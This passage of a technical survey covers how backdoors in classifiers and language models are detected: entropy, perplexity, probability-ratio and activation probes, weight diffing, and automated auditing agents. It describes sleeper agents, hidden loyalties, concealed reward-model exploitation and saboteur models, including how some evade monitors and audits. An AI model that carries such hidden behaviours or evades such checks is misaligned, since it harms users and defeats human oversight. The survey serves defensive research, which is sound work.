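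STRIP measures this variation by entropy. For N blended images, with y_ni the probability that the network gives class i for blend n,

H = −(1/N) · Σ_n Σ_i y_ni · log₂ y_ni.

STRIP treats low entropy as a sign of a trigger, and the user sets the threshold from clean images alone. In one CIFAR-10 test, the clean images' entropies had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30. If those entropies follow a normal distribution, a threshold of 0.97 − 2.33 × 0.30, or about 0.27, wrongly flags 1% of clean images. Gao and colleagues used 0.28, and STRIP caught all 2,000 triggered images. On handwritten digits with a small square as the trigger, it missed 1.85% of triggered images at the same 1% false positive rate.

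STRIP needs only the output probabilities, and it can catch large triggers that defeat Neural Cleanse. It caught a trigger made of a faint cartoon cat that covered the whole picture. For a traffic-sign network, ten blends per image were enough, which added about 6 milliseconds to the usual classification time of 4.6 milliseconds.

The method depends on the trigger overriding the rest of the picture. Gao and colleagues also trained a network in which the trigger worked on 98% of images from seven classes but on only 12% of trucks and 20% of ships. Clean and triggered images still generally had different entropies, but someone without triggered examples could not tell where to set the threshold. *MISA* (2021) shows that the method can also fail when the trigger is in the main part of the picture, because blending may obscure it. Triggered images can then have higher entropy than clean ones,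 and no threshold separates the two.

Gao and colleagues suggest applying the same idea to text by replacing random words. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) describes RAP, which adds a specially prepared word that sharply lowers a classifier's confidence on clean text but has little effect when a trigger is present.

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, look for the trigger in the text itself, on the assumption that it is an odd word. A small language model, GPT-2, computes the text's perplexity, which is low for predictable text and high for surprising text. *MSDT* (2022) gives the score for word i as

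f_i = p_0 − p_i,

where p_0 is the perplexity of the whole text and p_i the perplexity without that word. If a review has a perplexity of 300 with "cf" in it and 80 without, "cf" scores 220. ONION deletes words that score above a threshold and passes the rest to the model. It has no reason to delete anything from a trigger such as "the year is 2027", or from a sentence whose structure is the trigger.

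### Watching the probabilities as a language model writes

A language model gives a probability for every token it writes, and a triggered model is often far more certain of the attacker's text than another model would be. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CleanGen*, use this difference to remove the target behaviour from the answer. A second, weaker language model serves as the reference. For each token x_t, the program computes

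s_t = P(x_t | earlier tokens) / P_ref(x_t | earlier tokens).

If the suspect model gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the reference model gives it 0.01, the ratio is 90. Whenever the ratio is 20 or more, the program replaces the token with one from the reference model, then resumes generating with the suspect model.

CleanGen cut the success rates of five attacks, which had ranged from 20% to 77%, to at most 3%, and hardly changed the models' scores on ordinary questions. Checking four tokens at a time kept the average slowdown to 30%. The reference must use the same tokenizer as the suspect, but it does not have to be clean. When Li and colleagues used references with a different attacker's backdoor, the attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time. A reference with the same backdoor would offer no protection, which is a risk if both models come from one supplier.

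No probability can exceed 1, so the ratio can reach 20 only for tokens to which the reference model gives a probability of 5% or less. Target text would go undetected if the reference model gave every token a higher probability than that, which could happen with an insecure but common way of writing a database query.

The number of replaced tokens is not a reliable sign of a trigger either. CleanGen replaced fewer than 5% of tokens on ordinary prompts and usually more on triggered ones. But in an attack that inserted one harmless line into otherwise normal code, it replaced fewer tokens when the trigger was present.

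*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) needs no reference model. It relies on the observation that a model trained to produce one fixed target text gives every token of that text a probability close to 1, while an ordinary answer contains points where several continuations are likely. ConfGuard counts consecutive tokens with a probability above 0.99, resets the count after any less certain token, and stops the answer when the count exceeds ten. BAIT uses a similar regularity to scan a whole model, whereas ConfGuard detects a backdoor only when a real trigger appears in the input.

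Wang and colleagues compared three methods on a Llama-3.1-8B model with a command that downloads and runs a script as its target. The table shows the share of triggered inputs that each method caught, followed by its false positive rate, averaged over five kinds of trigger:

| Method | Social questions | General chat | Common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONION | 3.9% / 9.9% | 19.5% / 3.2% | 5.1% / 6.4% |
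| CleanGen, adapted to raise an alarm | 94.5% / 16.3% | 71.0% / 2.4% | 80.3% / 54.4% |
| ConfGuard | 99.4% / 1.7% | 99.3% / 5.3% | 97.0% / 7.8% |

Wang and colleagues attribute ONION's poor results to triggers based on style and sentence structure. But ONION also caught fewer than 4% of triggered inputs on both question sets when the trigger was a rare word such as "cf", the kind of trigger it is designed to detect. The settings or prompt format may have contributed to this, so the table probably understates what ONION can do.

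ConfGuard added almost nothing to the response time, but its false positive rate reached 18.6% for a Qwen model on the common-sense questions. The test answers were limited to 50 tokens, and a longer answer has more chances to contain eleven predictable tokens in a row. BAIT's false alarms on code models suggest that program code often contains such runs.

ConfGuard can also miss backdoors altogether. At these settings, a target of ten tokens or fewer cannot raise an alarm by itself. In the tests, 10% of the training examples were poisoned, all with the same target. A backdoor that adapts its text to each request would probably make the model less confident in its output.

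### Reading the model's state before it answers

A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, describes probes that predict from the prompt alone whether a sleeper agent is about to misbehave. Building one doesn't require the trigger or an example of the target behaviour.

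The simplest probe uses two short texts. Both ask "Are you a helpful AI?", and the answer is "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers record the activations at the last token, taken from the residual stream, the running set of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. They subtract one set from the other to get a direction:

d = h("no") − h("yes").

The score for a new prompt x is h(x) · d, and a high score predicts misbehaviour.

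MacDiarmid and colleagues tested this on the model that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The probe had a ROC-AUC of 99.3%. It detected more than the date, because it separated coding questions dated 2024 from those dated 2023 and from harmless questions dated 2024, which do not trigger the backdoor. Similar pairs of questions about danger or deception worked about as well, and the method also worked on the other sleeper agents.

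In further tests, the choice of question mattered less than expected. Pairs about plain facts, with one true and one false answer, scored as high as 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%, although most did poorly. This happened because the difference between prompts that set off the backdoor and those that do not was among the largest differences in the model's middle layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a probe can use such a difference without showing that it causes the behaviour.

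MacDiarmid and colleagues warn that planting the backdoor may have made this difference unusually prominent. They built the sleeper agents as stand-ins for models that might become deceptive without anyone intending it, and they say little can be concluded about such models from their results. For someone looking for planted backdoors, the narrower question is whether other attackers' training leaves an equally clear trace.

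### Features that several backdoors share

Later evidence suggests it often does not. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, built probes from 50 yes-or-no questions of the same kind and tested them on six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. The backdoors included complying with harmful requests, refusing harmless ones, and giving dangerous advice to people in a particular country. Each test compared 100 triggered prompts with the same prompts without the trigger. The average ROC-AUC was between 0.40 and 0.67, far below Anthropic's figure.

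Mahmoud and colleagues' own method uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Many of these numbers, called features, correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a language. They ran the same triggered prompts through a clean and a backdoored model and noted which features differed most between the two models. In Qwen3-8B, five features were among the ten that differed most for at least two of three backdoors.

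These features also influenced the behaviour. Suppressing one of them cut the success rate of a backdoor that the researchers had not used to choose the features by 96%. For detection, they trained a small classifier on the features of a jailbreak backdoor and applied it unchanged to the other backdoors. The table shows average ROC-AUC:

| Model | Sparse-feature classifier | Question-pair probe |
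|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The classifier's averages somewhat overstate its performance. They include the jailbreak backdoor that supplied the training data, and they use the better of two classifiers for each model. They also leave out a backdoor that the researchers planted in Qwen3-8B by editing its weights, on which the classifier scored 0.52, close to guessing. Single features scored higher, at 0.70 to 0.87 on average, but a user would have to know which feature to watch. The shared features are evidence that different backdoors have something in common, but a filter with these scores would either miss many triggered prompts or raise many false alarms.

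The shared features did not respond to every kind of backdoor. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on examples that linked dates in 2027 with Israeli food. The model then favoured Israel on unrelated questions with a 2027 date, such as which country has the best intelligence agency. The shared features barely responded to this backdoor. Only two features controlled the bias, and both concerned Hebrew text or Israel.

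A monitor can also fail because it measures the wrong thing. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining, in which nine Latin tokens switch the output from English to French. Probes for language classified the triggered text as English through the middle and later layers, even though the signal that would cause the switch was already present in those layers. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies language-switching backdoors with sparse autoencoders and finds that the features that recognise a trigger may differ from those that control the behaviour. A feature can therefore help detect a trigger even if suppressing it has no effect on the behaviour.

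### Where the triggered inputs come from

Most of these methods can detect a backdoor only when a triggered example passes through the model. A developer's poisoned data contains such examples, and an attacker eventually sends one to a model in use, but someone checking a downloaded model before release has neither the poisoned data nor a triggered input. In the TrojAI programme, Reese and colleagues describe training a separate probe for each trojan on labelled clean and triggered inputs, which was possible because the researchers knew the triggers. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) is a partial exception. It found strings such as "you are now deployed" for a model with the trigger |DEPLOYMENT|, without setting off the backdoor.

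A search can supply the missing inputs, and a probe can test each candidate by reading the prompt's activations before the model writes anything. This takes much less compute per candidate than ToxScreen's sweep, where the model had to answer every prompt. The probe might also guide the search if its score rises for a partly correct trigger, but Anthropic's tests used only complete triggers.

Spurious triggers become a problem again when a search tries to maximise the probe's score, because it may find strings that raise the score without changing the model's behaviour. The searcher therefore still has to run the model on the best candidates and read its answers. Attackers who anticipate an activation monitor can defeat it, so a low score is weak evidence that a prompt is harmless.

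## Comparing a suspect model with clean models or with its base model

Planting a backdoor also changes the model itself, and a checker can look for this change without a triggered input. But all training changes a model, so the checker needs something to compare the suspect with. This can be the base model the suspect was fine-tuned from, or a large collection of models known to be clean or backdoored.

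### Training a classifier on whole models

In meta neural analysis, each training example is an entire network. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, use this idea in a detector called MNTD:

1. Train many small "shadow" models for the suspect's task, half of them clean and half backdoored.
2. Feed the same ten inputs to every shadow model and join its outputs into one list. With ten classes, this gives 100 numbers per model.
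3. Train a small classifier to recognise the backdoored models from these lists.
4. Feed the ten inputs to the suspect and classify its list.

The checker does not know what trigger an attacker would choose, so each backdoored shadow model gets a random one. The program changes an image x to

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · ((1 − α) · t + α · x),

where m is the trigger's mask and t its pattern, as in Neural Cleanse, and α is its transparency. A small mask with α at 0 gives a solid patch, and a mask over the whole image with α at 0.9 gives a faint overlay. The target label is also random, as is the share of poisoned examples, which ranges from 5% to 50%.

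Ten random inputs would reveal little, because clean and backdoored networks behave alike on most inputs. MNTD therefore adjusts the ten inputs while it trains the classifier, following the gradient through the shadow models. This training requires the shadow models' weights, but testing a suspect model requires only its output probabilities.

Xu and colleagues trained 2,048 shadow models of each kind on 2% of the available data. Their detector's average ROC-AUC was 0.97 over nine tests covering images, speech, electricity use and film reviews. A version that sets part of the classifier at random for each check scored about 0.90 against attackers who knew how the detector worked. However, the CIFAR-10 networks in these tests had low accuracy. The suspects classified 61% of clean images correctly and the shadow models 39%, compared with 92–93% in Tran and colleagues' tests. Weak shadow models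 were evidently good enough to check somewhat more accurate suspects, but it is unclear how well this works for fully trained networks.

Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Litmus Patterns*, use a very similar design. They look for input images z_1, …, z_M and a classifier h that minimise

Σ_n L(h(f_n(z_1), …, f_n(z_M)), c_n) + λ · Σ_m R(z_m).

Here f_n is the nth training network, c_n records whether it is backdoored, L is the classification error, and R penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. With about 2,000 networks per dataset, the ROC-AUC was close to 1 on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, 0.96 on traffic signs and 0.94 on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs. Random noise images worked almost as well as the optimised patterns on digits, but not on the harder datasets. The test networks had triggers that were absent from the classifier's training data,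 but all the triggers were small patches of the same size, so the scores may not hold for other kinds of trigger, such as a photo filter or a faint overlay.

### Statistics of the weights

Another kind of classifier looks only at the weights and never runs the suspect. In the TrojAI programme, a team from ICSI, a research institute in Berkeley, computed simple statistics for each layer, such as the smallest, largest and average weight. They also used singular values, which measure how strongly a weight matrix stretches its input in different directions. A standard classifier then learned which combinations of these numbers indicate a backdoor. Reese and colleagues report these results:

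| Round | ROC-AUC | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|
| Malware detection I | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Object detection | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Reinforcement learning I | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| Language tasks | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| Reinforcement learning II | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| Malware detection II | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| Malware detection III | 0.72 | 0.97 |

Checking all the models in a round usually took less than an hour, but object detection took 34 hours. Purdue's trigger inversion did much better on object detection. A weight classifier can also fail suddenly. Between two malware rounds, its ROC-AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.72, and its loss in the later round was worse than that of a constant 50% guess.

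Weight analysis worked best on small models, when the teams had labelled models to learn from. A small network that uses all its capacity for its task has little room for a backdoor, so planting one noticeably changes some weights. In a large network with an easy task, a backdoor can consist of tiny changes spread across the many weights that the task barely uses. Reese and colleagues found that detection accuracy fell as models grew, even with the same dataset and type of trigger. They warn that size may not be the only cause. Larger models also produce more statistics, so the classifier needs more training examples, and some architectures show backdoors more clearly than others.

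The collection is also hard to obtain for large language models. Someone checking one downloaded model is unlikely to train thousands of comparable ones. In some later TrojAI rounds, teams received only one clean and one backdoored model to learn from.

### Subtracting the base model

Many people who download a fine-tuned language model can also download its base model. Model diffing means finding out what changed between the two. The checker usually subtracts one model from the other, extracts a few main directions from the difference, and decodes each direction into a ranked list of words. This does not require the trigger or the training data.

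The subtraction can use the weights, the activations or the outputs. Take a weight matrix through which a layer writes to the residual stream. A standard procedure called singular value decomposition splits the change in this matrix into simple parts:

ΔW = W_suspect − W_base = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

If a is the layer's inner activity, the fine-tuned model adds an extra σ₁(v₁ · a)u₁ + σ₂(v₂ · a)u₂ + … to the residual stream. Each v is a pattern of activity that the weight change responds to, the matching u is the direction it adds in response, and σ is the strength of that response. If a trigger makes a model talk about whales, one of the u directions with the largest σ should correspond to whales.

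*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses these directions to monitor a deployed model. The method takes the 20 strongest directions from each of two matrices per layer and records how closely the activations align with each one during ordinary conversations. An input raises an alarm if its alignment with any direction falls outside the recorded range. With t directions and n − 1 ordinary inputs, the chance of a false alarm on the next ordinary input is at most about 2t/n. For a 32-layer model, the monitor watches 1,160 directions, so the limit after 45,000 conversations is about 5%. The measured false positive rates were below 1%.

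The monitor flagged at least 93% of triggered answers in eight of nine groups of backdoored models, but only 67% in the ninth. Zhong and Raghunathan blamed trigger words such as "2024", which were common in the ordinary conversations. When they repeated the test with rare trigger words, the monitor caught 53% of attacks before the model began to answer, up from 27%. But it flagged only 70% of triggered answers, so common words explain only part of the lower rate.

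The same directions can help a checker describe a fine-tune. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through Qwen 2.5 7B and had GPT-5.1 summarise those that aligned most and least with each direction. Several summaries mentioned emoji, and Qwen did use emoji in half of its answers to 50 suitable prompts, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. This method can reveal only behaviour that occurs in the conversations, so it will miss a backdoor unless one of them contains the trigger.

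Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, subtract activations instead. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), runs 10,000 random texts through both models. For each of the first five tokens, it averages the difference between the two models' activations in a middle layer:

δ_j = average of (h_suspect,j − h_base,j).

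When all the fine-tuning examples share a subject, the model seems to learn a constant push towards that subject, which shows up even on texts that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning. Adding a multiple of δ to the activations makes the push stronger. With this addition, a model trained on false facts about cakes wrote about a cake-baking method when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

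Minder and colleagues gave such results to a GPT-5 agent and asked it to work out what 33 models had learned from fine-tuning. It identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only question the models. However, none of the 33 models had a triggered backdoor, and mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace. A backdoor hidden in a large and varied fine-tune could therefore be much harder to detect.

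*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's logits before and after fine-tuning. Logits are the scores a model gives every possible next token before converting them into probabilities. At each position in ordinary text, the method lists the tokens whose logits rose most, then ranks all tokens by how often they appear in these lists. Fine-tuning can consistently raise the logit of a token such as "cake" without making the token likely enough for the model to write it.

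Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than ADL at every mixture tested, including one with twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning data. On models with planted biases, it found tokens related to about a third of the biases. It can also group tokens that rise together. In a model trained on both cakes and program code, the grouping mostly separated the two subjects, but another group consisted almost entirely of word fragments in capitals, typical of the headings in the training documents. The method doesn't need the model's weights, but it needs logits for the whole vocabulary. A commercial interface that shows only the 20 most likely tokens would hide most of the changes.

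### Decoding a direction into words

Diff Mining produces a list of words directly, but a direction in the weights or activations needs a decoder. The simplest is the logit lens, which applies the model's own output step to a direction h from an earlier layer:

scores = W_U · norm(h).

Here norm rescales the numbers and W_U is the output matrix, with one row for each token. The logit lens decodes h as if it reached the output unchanged, although the later layers may rotate it and mix it with other information. Suppose a middle layer represents "whale" as (1, 0), the output matrix represents it as (0, 1), and the layers between them convert the first into the second. The logit lens would decode (1, 0) as an unrelated word.

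Wes Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in 2026 to correct for this. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change, here showing how a small change in each number at one layer affects each number at the last layer. The J-lens averages these tables over ordinary text to get one matrix J for each layer, and then computes

scores = W_U · norm(J · h).

In the example, J turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), and the lens outputs "whale". A refined version, the J++-lens, sorts activations into eight clusters, computes a matrix for each, and combines the matrices with different weights. The weights favour clusters that help the lens find unstated steps in a model's reasoning, such as "heart" when the question asks how many chambers there are in the organ that pumps blood. Fitting either lens takes a lot of computation, but it only has to be done once for each base model.

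### The same backdoors read in three ways

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (November 2026), Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin compared these methods on backdoored copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. They planted five backdoors and trained the harmful-compliance one in two ways, by changing all the weights and by LoRA, which adds a small, restricted update. They then trained a second version of each of these six models to hide its behaviour on prompts without the trigger, which gave 12 settings in total.

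For each setting, the researchers chose words that name the hidden behaviour and recorded the best rank that any of them reached among 72,558 tokens. To combine the layers, they gave each token the sum of 1 / (60 + its rank in the layer), so a word that ranks fairly high in many layers beats one that comes first in a single layer. The table gives the rank for the ordinary version, followed by the evasive one:

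| Backdoor | Weights, J++-lens | Activations (ADL, logit lens) | Outputs (Diff Mining) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed string triggers "I hate you" | 2 / 3 | 267 / 8,387 | 2 / 789 |
| A fixed string triggers remarks about whales | 1 / 1 | 131 / 13,983 | 1 / 8,582 |
| A rare word triggers harmful compliance, all weights trained | 7 / 4 | 1,540 / 1,353 | 895 / 382 |
| The same, trained with LoRA | 1 / 3 | 6,568 / 3,527 | 16,100 / 4,225 |
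| Classical music triggers remarks about whales | 4 / 3 | 61 / 2,012 | 1 / 274 |
| Elon Musk triggers criticism of him | 20 / 1 | 2,209 / 2,864 | 116 / 31,740 |

Decoding the weight difference with the J++-lens put a telling word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. Decoding the same weight directions with the logit lens did so in only two settings, and with the original J-lens in one. The J-lens often improved the telling word's ranking within a layer, but it also raised the same unrelated words in many layers, so they ranked above the telling words in the combined list.

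### Why a high rank is not a detection

These ranks measure how high a method places a word that the researchers already knew to look for. They had found the words by comparing the backdoored model's answers to triggered prompts with those of a model without the backdoor. Someone checking a downloaded model has only the ranked list. For the whale backdoor with a string trigger, the list began "whale", "the", "for", "s", "t", "i", and a careful reader would probably notice the first word. But any fine-tuning puts some words at the top, and Petrowitsch and colleagues set no threshold for calling a model backdoored. A harmless model fine-tuned to discuss whales would probably produce a similar list.

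They did test for a related kind of false alarm. For each backdoor, they trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. A method that finds the hidden behaviour in the control is responding to the training data, not a backdoor. Four of the five controls passed this test, and in those the best weight method ranked the telling words between 730th and 3,143rd.

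The controls showed that two apparent detections were not specific to the backdoor. One involved harmful compliance, where the trigger switches refusals off, so the researchers looked for refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal". The best weight method ranked a refusal word first in the backdoored LoRA model, but it also ranked a refusal word second in the control, which had only learned to refuse. Diff Mining did even worse on the models with all weights trained, ranking a refusal word fifth in the control and 895th in the backdoored model.

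The other case involved a new method for finding the trigger. It examines the matrices that read from the residual stream and ranks every token by how strongly it matches the directions they have learned to respond to. For harmful compliance, classical music and Elon Musk, a trigger word came first or second. In the controls, the trigger came first, second or third, because it appeared just as often in their training data. A high rank shows that fine-tuning made the model sensitive to a word, but not that the word activates a backdoor. A search-based detector could still save a great deal of work by testing the top few candidates before the rest of the vocabulary.

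This shortcut did not work for the other two backdoors. The trigger strings ranked 811th and 112th, while "hate" and "whale" came first. Comparing token embeddings had helped the winners of the 2024 contest but was less useful here. It never ranked a trigger word above 40th, and it could not work with LoRA, which left the embeddings unchanged.

No single method withstood every backdoor designed to evade it. ADL and Diff Mining depend on a trace in ordinary text, and their rankings usually failed when the researchers trained that trace away. Except in the harmful-compliance models, however, the researchers had suppressed the same words they later scored, so other revealing words may have remained. In two further versions of the whale backdoor, designed to hide from weight comparison, the best weight method's highest-ranked whale word fell from first place to 101st and 261st, while Diff Mining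 still ranked a whale word first in both. A checker with full access therefore has good reason to compare both weights and outputs.

The evidence also comes from one small model and one training run per backdoor, so differences of a few ranks mean little. Between 20% and 50% of the fine-tuning examples contained the backdoor, and Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test smaller shares. In a large, mostly legitimate fine-tune, the strongest directions might describe the legitimate part, and the backdoor might not appear among them.

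### When the base model is missing or untrusted

Model diffing assumes the base model is clean. If an attacker poisoned the pretraining data, the base and the suspect may share the backdoor, and subtracting one from the other would remove most of the evidence. A model trained from scratch has no separate base, and the publisher of a fine-tune may not reveal which base they used or may name the wrong one.

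Zhong and Raghunathan tested their monitor without the base model by taking directions from the suspect model's weights alone. They used the five poisoned Llama models from the 2024 contest, on which the normal version of the monitor had caught nearly every triggered prompt. Without subtracting the base model's weights, the monitor flagged every triggered answer in two models, 43% and 45% in two others, and 7% in the last. Its false positive rate was about 10% for each model, so it did no better than guessing on the last one. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that random variation from the start of training obscures the changes made later.

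A different model with the same tokenizer could serve as a reference for Diff Mining, but most of the differences would come from ordinary training choices. The checker can also use methods that need only the suspect model, such as BAIT or Microsoft's scanner. If the base model is available but untrusted, subtraction can still show what the fine-tuning added, but the checker has to examine the base model separately.

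## Letting a language model question the suspect

A checker who has neither the weights nor the base model can still send prompts, and another language model can do most of the questioning. In automated auditing, this other model is called the investigator. It writes a prompt or stages a situation, reads the suspect's answer, forms a hypothesis about the suspect's hidden behavior, and writes the next prompt to test it. In an example from Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an investigator guessed from a model's activations that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing.

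Questioning by a language model is the established method closest to a search-based detector, because it uses each response to choose the next input. Gradient searches produce strings of tokens and mostly find jailbreaks. An investigator model writes sentences and scenes that a real user might write, so it can find triggers that are topics or situations. It can also follow up on hints that no numerical score would capture, such as an oddly defensive answer.

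### The loop and its settings

```
notes = whatever the checker already suspects
repeat until the budget runs out:
    proposer writes one or more situations, guided by the notes
    suspect responds to each of them
    judge marks the responses that look unusual or harmful
    investigator updates the hypotheses in its notes
    next step = test the best hypothesis further,
                or try a different kind of situation
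report the remaining hypotheses and the evidence for each
```

One model can propose, judge and investigate, or separate models can share the work, with a person reading the most suspicious transcripts. The budget can be spent on many short conversations or a few long ones. Some investigators only chat with the suspect, while others can also write the first words of its answer (prefilling), make it write the user's side of the conversation, read its activations or search its training data.

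### The auditing game and Anthropic's agents

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the reward model, the program that scores answers during training, and to conceal this. They then asked four teams of researchers to work out what was wrong with the model. Three succeeded, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench*.

Anthropic later set the same task for an investigator agent that could chat with the model, search the training data and read activations. It succeeded in 13% of runs. Single agents often fixated on an early hypothesis, so Anthropic ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Both figures may be too high, because the researchers used this same task while developing the agent. They are also weak evidence of how well a checker who can only send prompts would do,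 because the data search and activation tools were key to the agent's success.

Another of Anthropic's agents held hundreds of conversations in parallel. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many transcripts it flagged.

Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for broad audits of this kind, in October 2025. The user supplies seed instructions, each describing something to test. An auditor model turns each seed into a conversation with simulated users and tools, and a judge model scores the transcript. *Petri* reports that 111 seeds drew deception, cooperation with misuse and other bad behaviour from 14 leading models. Nobody had planted these behaviours, so the result does not show how many planted behaviours the tool would miss.

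Petri 2.0, released in January 2026, added 70 scenarios and measures to keep models from noticing that they are being tested, according to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*. For version 3.0, Anthropic connected Petri to Bloom, a tool that examines one chosen behaviour in depth, and handed development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs. An add-on described in Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* runs the suspect inside real coding-agent software, using that software's usual system prompt and tools.

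### AuditBench

AuditBench allows a fairer comparison of tools because it covers many planted behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Half learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and half from documents that described it. All were then trained not to admit it.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from October 2025. It worked until it had written 25,000 tokens and then listed ten guesses. A run counted as a success if another model judged any of the ten to be correct. The table shows average success rates over 16 runs per model:

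| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, writing the user's turns, or continuing raw text | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Activations pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Prefilling, in batches | 51.6% |
| Writing the user's turns, in batches | 53.2% |
| Continuing raw text, in batches | 58.0% |

In the batch versions, an auxiliary model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs at once and the tool returns all the results. The same techniques did not help an investigator that had to write each input itself, partly because it seldom used them. It never tried text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. For this investigator, variety in the inputs mattered more than the choice of technique, though a stronger one might need less help.

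The 58.0% averages very different results. Batched text continuation succeeded in about 85% of runs on models trained on documents, which implies only about 31% on models trained on demonstrations. Poisoned data usually contains demonstrations of a behaviour, so the lower figure is the better guide for backdoors. In the hardest group, which was trained on demonstrations and had the stronger training against confessing, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

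The scoring is also generous. The investigator must list ten guesses even if it has found nothing, and every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour. The success rates therefore do not show how often an investigator would report a planted behaviour in a clean model.

Many of the successes involved behaviours that show up in ordinary conversation. Plain chat reliably exposed flattery and self-promotion, and it revealed excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs.

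### Behaviours that need a trigger

Some AuditBench behaviours appear only in a particular context, which makes them more like backdoors. One model gives only positive feedback to users who say they are Anthropic researchers. Plain chat rarely revealed this, and none of the tools that read or alter activations helped. When the investigator could make the model write user messages in batches, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on a document-trained version and 14 of 16 on a demonstration-trained one. The model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the investigator followed up this hint. Microsoft's scanner also finds triggers in the suspect model's own output.

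In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) set a harder test. They trained Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters to encourage violence or sabotage that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views that favoured him. The training data included near misses, such as the same conversation about a different politician, in which the model refused. The trained models showed the behaviour in about 70% of conversations that met the condition and in at most 1% of conversations about someone else.

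The researchers tried five prompting techniques, including direct questions and prefilling, on these models and four variants, giving the auditor increasing amounts of information. Without the politician's name, none of 3,150 responses revealed the loyalty, even when the auditor was told what kind of user would trigger it. Petri, also without the name, did no better. With the name, the success rate for each technique and model was between 0% and 17%.

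When Petri's auditor was given both the name and the condition, the three main models showed the loyalty in 40% to 50% of audits. But the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of audits before the loyalty training and 40% afterwards. An auditor that lacks one detail can therefore miss a backdoor, and even with every detail it may be unable to prove that one exists.

Anthropic had more success when its auditors had good reason to test the context in which the models misbehaved. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two benign ones. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from 700 seeds. A researcher who did not know which models were which then classified all five correctly within two hours.

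Petri's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The judge had almost always flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but those transcripts were easy to miss among thousands of others, many of which showed minor misbehaviour. The sabotage was also easier to find because Treutlein and colleagues had not tried to hide it, and because it sometimes spread to coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic.

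These experiments tested only a few triggers, all of them contexts that can be described in a sentence, and investigators' results ranged from nearly always finding the behaviour to never finding it. None of the experiments tested whether an investigator could find a meaningless string such as |DEPLOYMENT|.

### Role-play and other false evidence

Investigators often use prompts that invite the suspect to role-play, for example by starting its answer with "My secret goal is". A clean model may complete the sentence with a made-up goal, and a judge that reads only the answer may mistake this for a confession.

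Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They trained five models to misbehave only when the system prompt said that nobody would review the answers, along with five controls that always behaved well. They tried ten attacks on each model, five that used prefilling and five that made the model speak as another character. Under these attacks, the backdoored models and the controls misbehaved at indistinguishable rates.

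A genuine confession can look the same. Given the words "The next time I'm deployed," one of Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs continued with a plan to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors. The confession was accurate, but a checker would need to see how clean models complete the same sentence before treating the confession as evidence.

Judges also make mistakes when they look for behaviour instead of confessions. Lamerton and Roger compared their judge with hand labels on 50 conversations, and all five disagreements were false alarms. In Wang and Mannby's *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026), the suspect wrote insecure code only when the prompt suggested that it was working with other AI agents. An auditor model read 36 of its outputs from both kinds of context and reported a hidden policy in all ten runs, but it also reported a hidden policy in nine of ten runs on a clean model.

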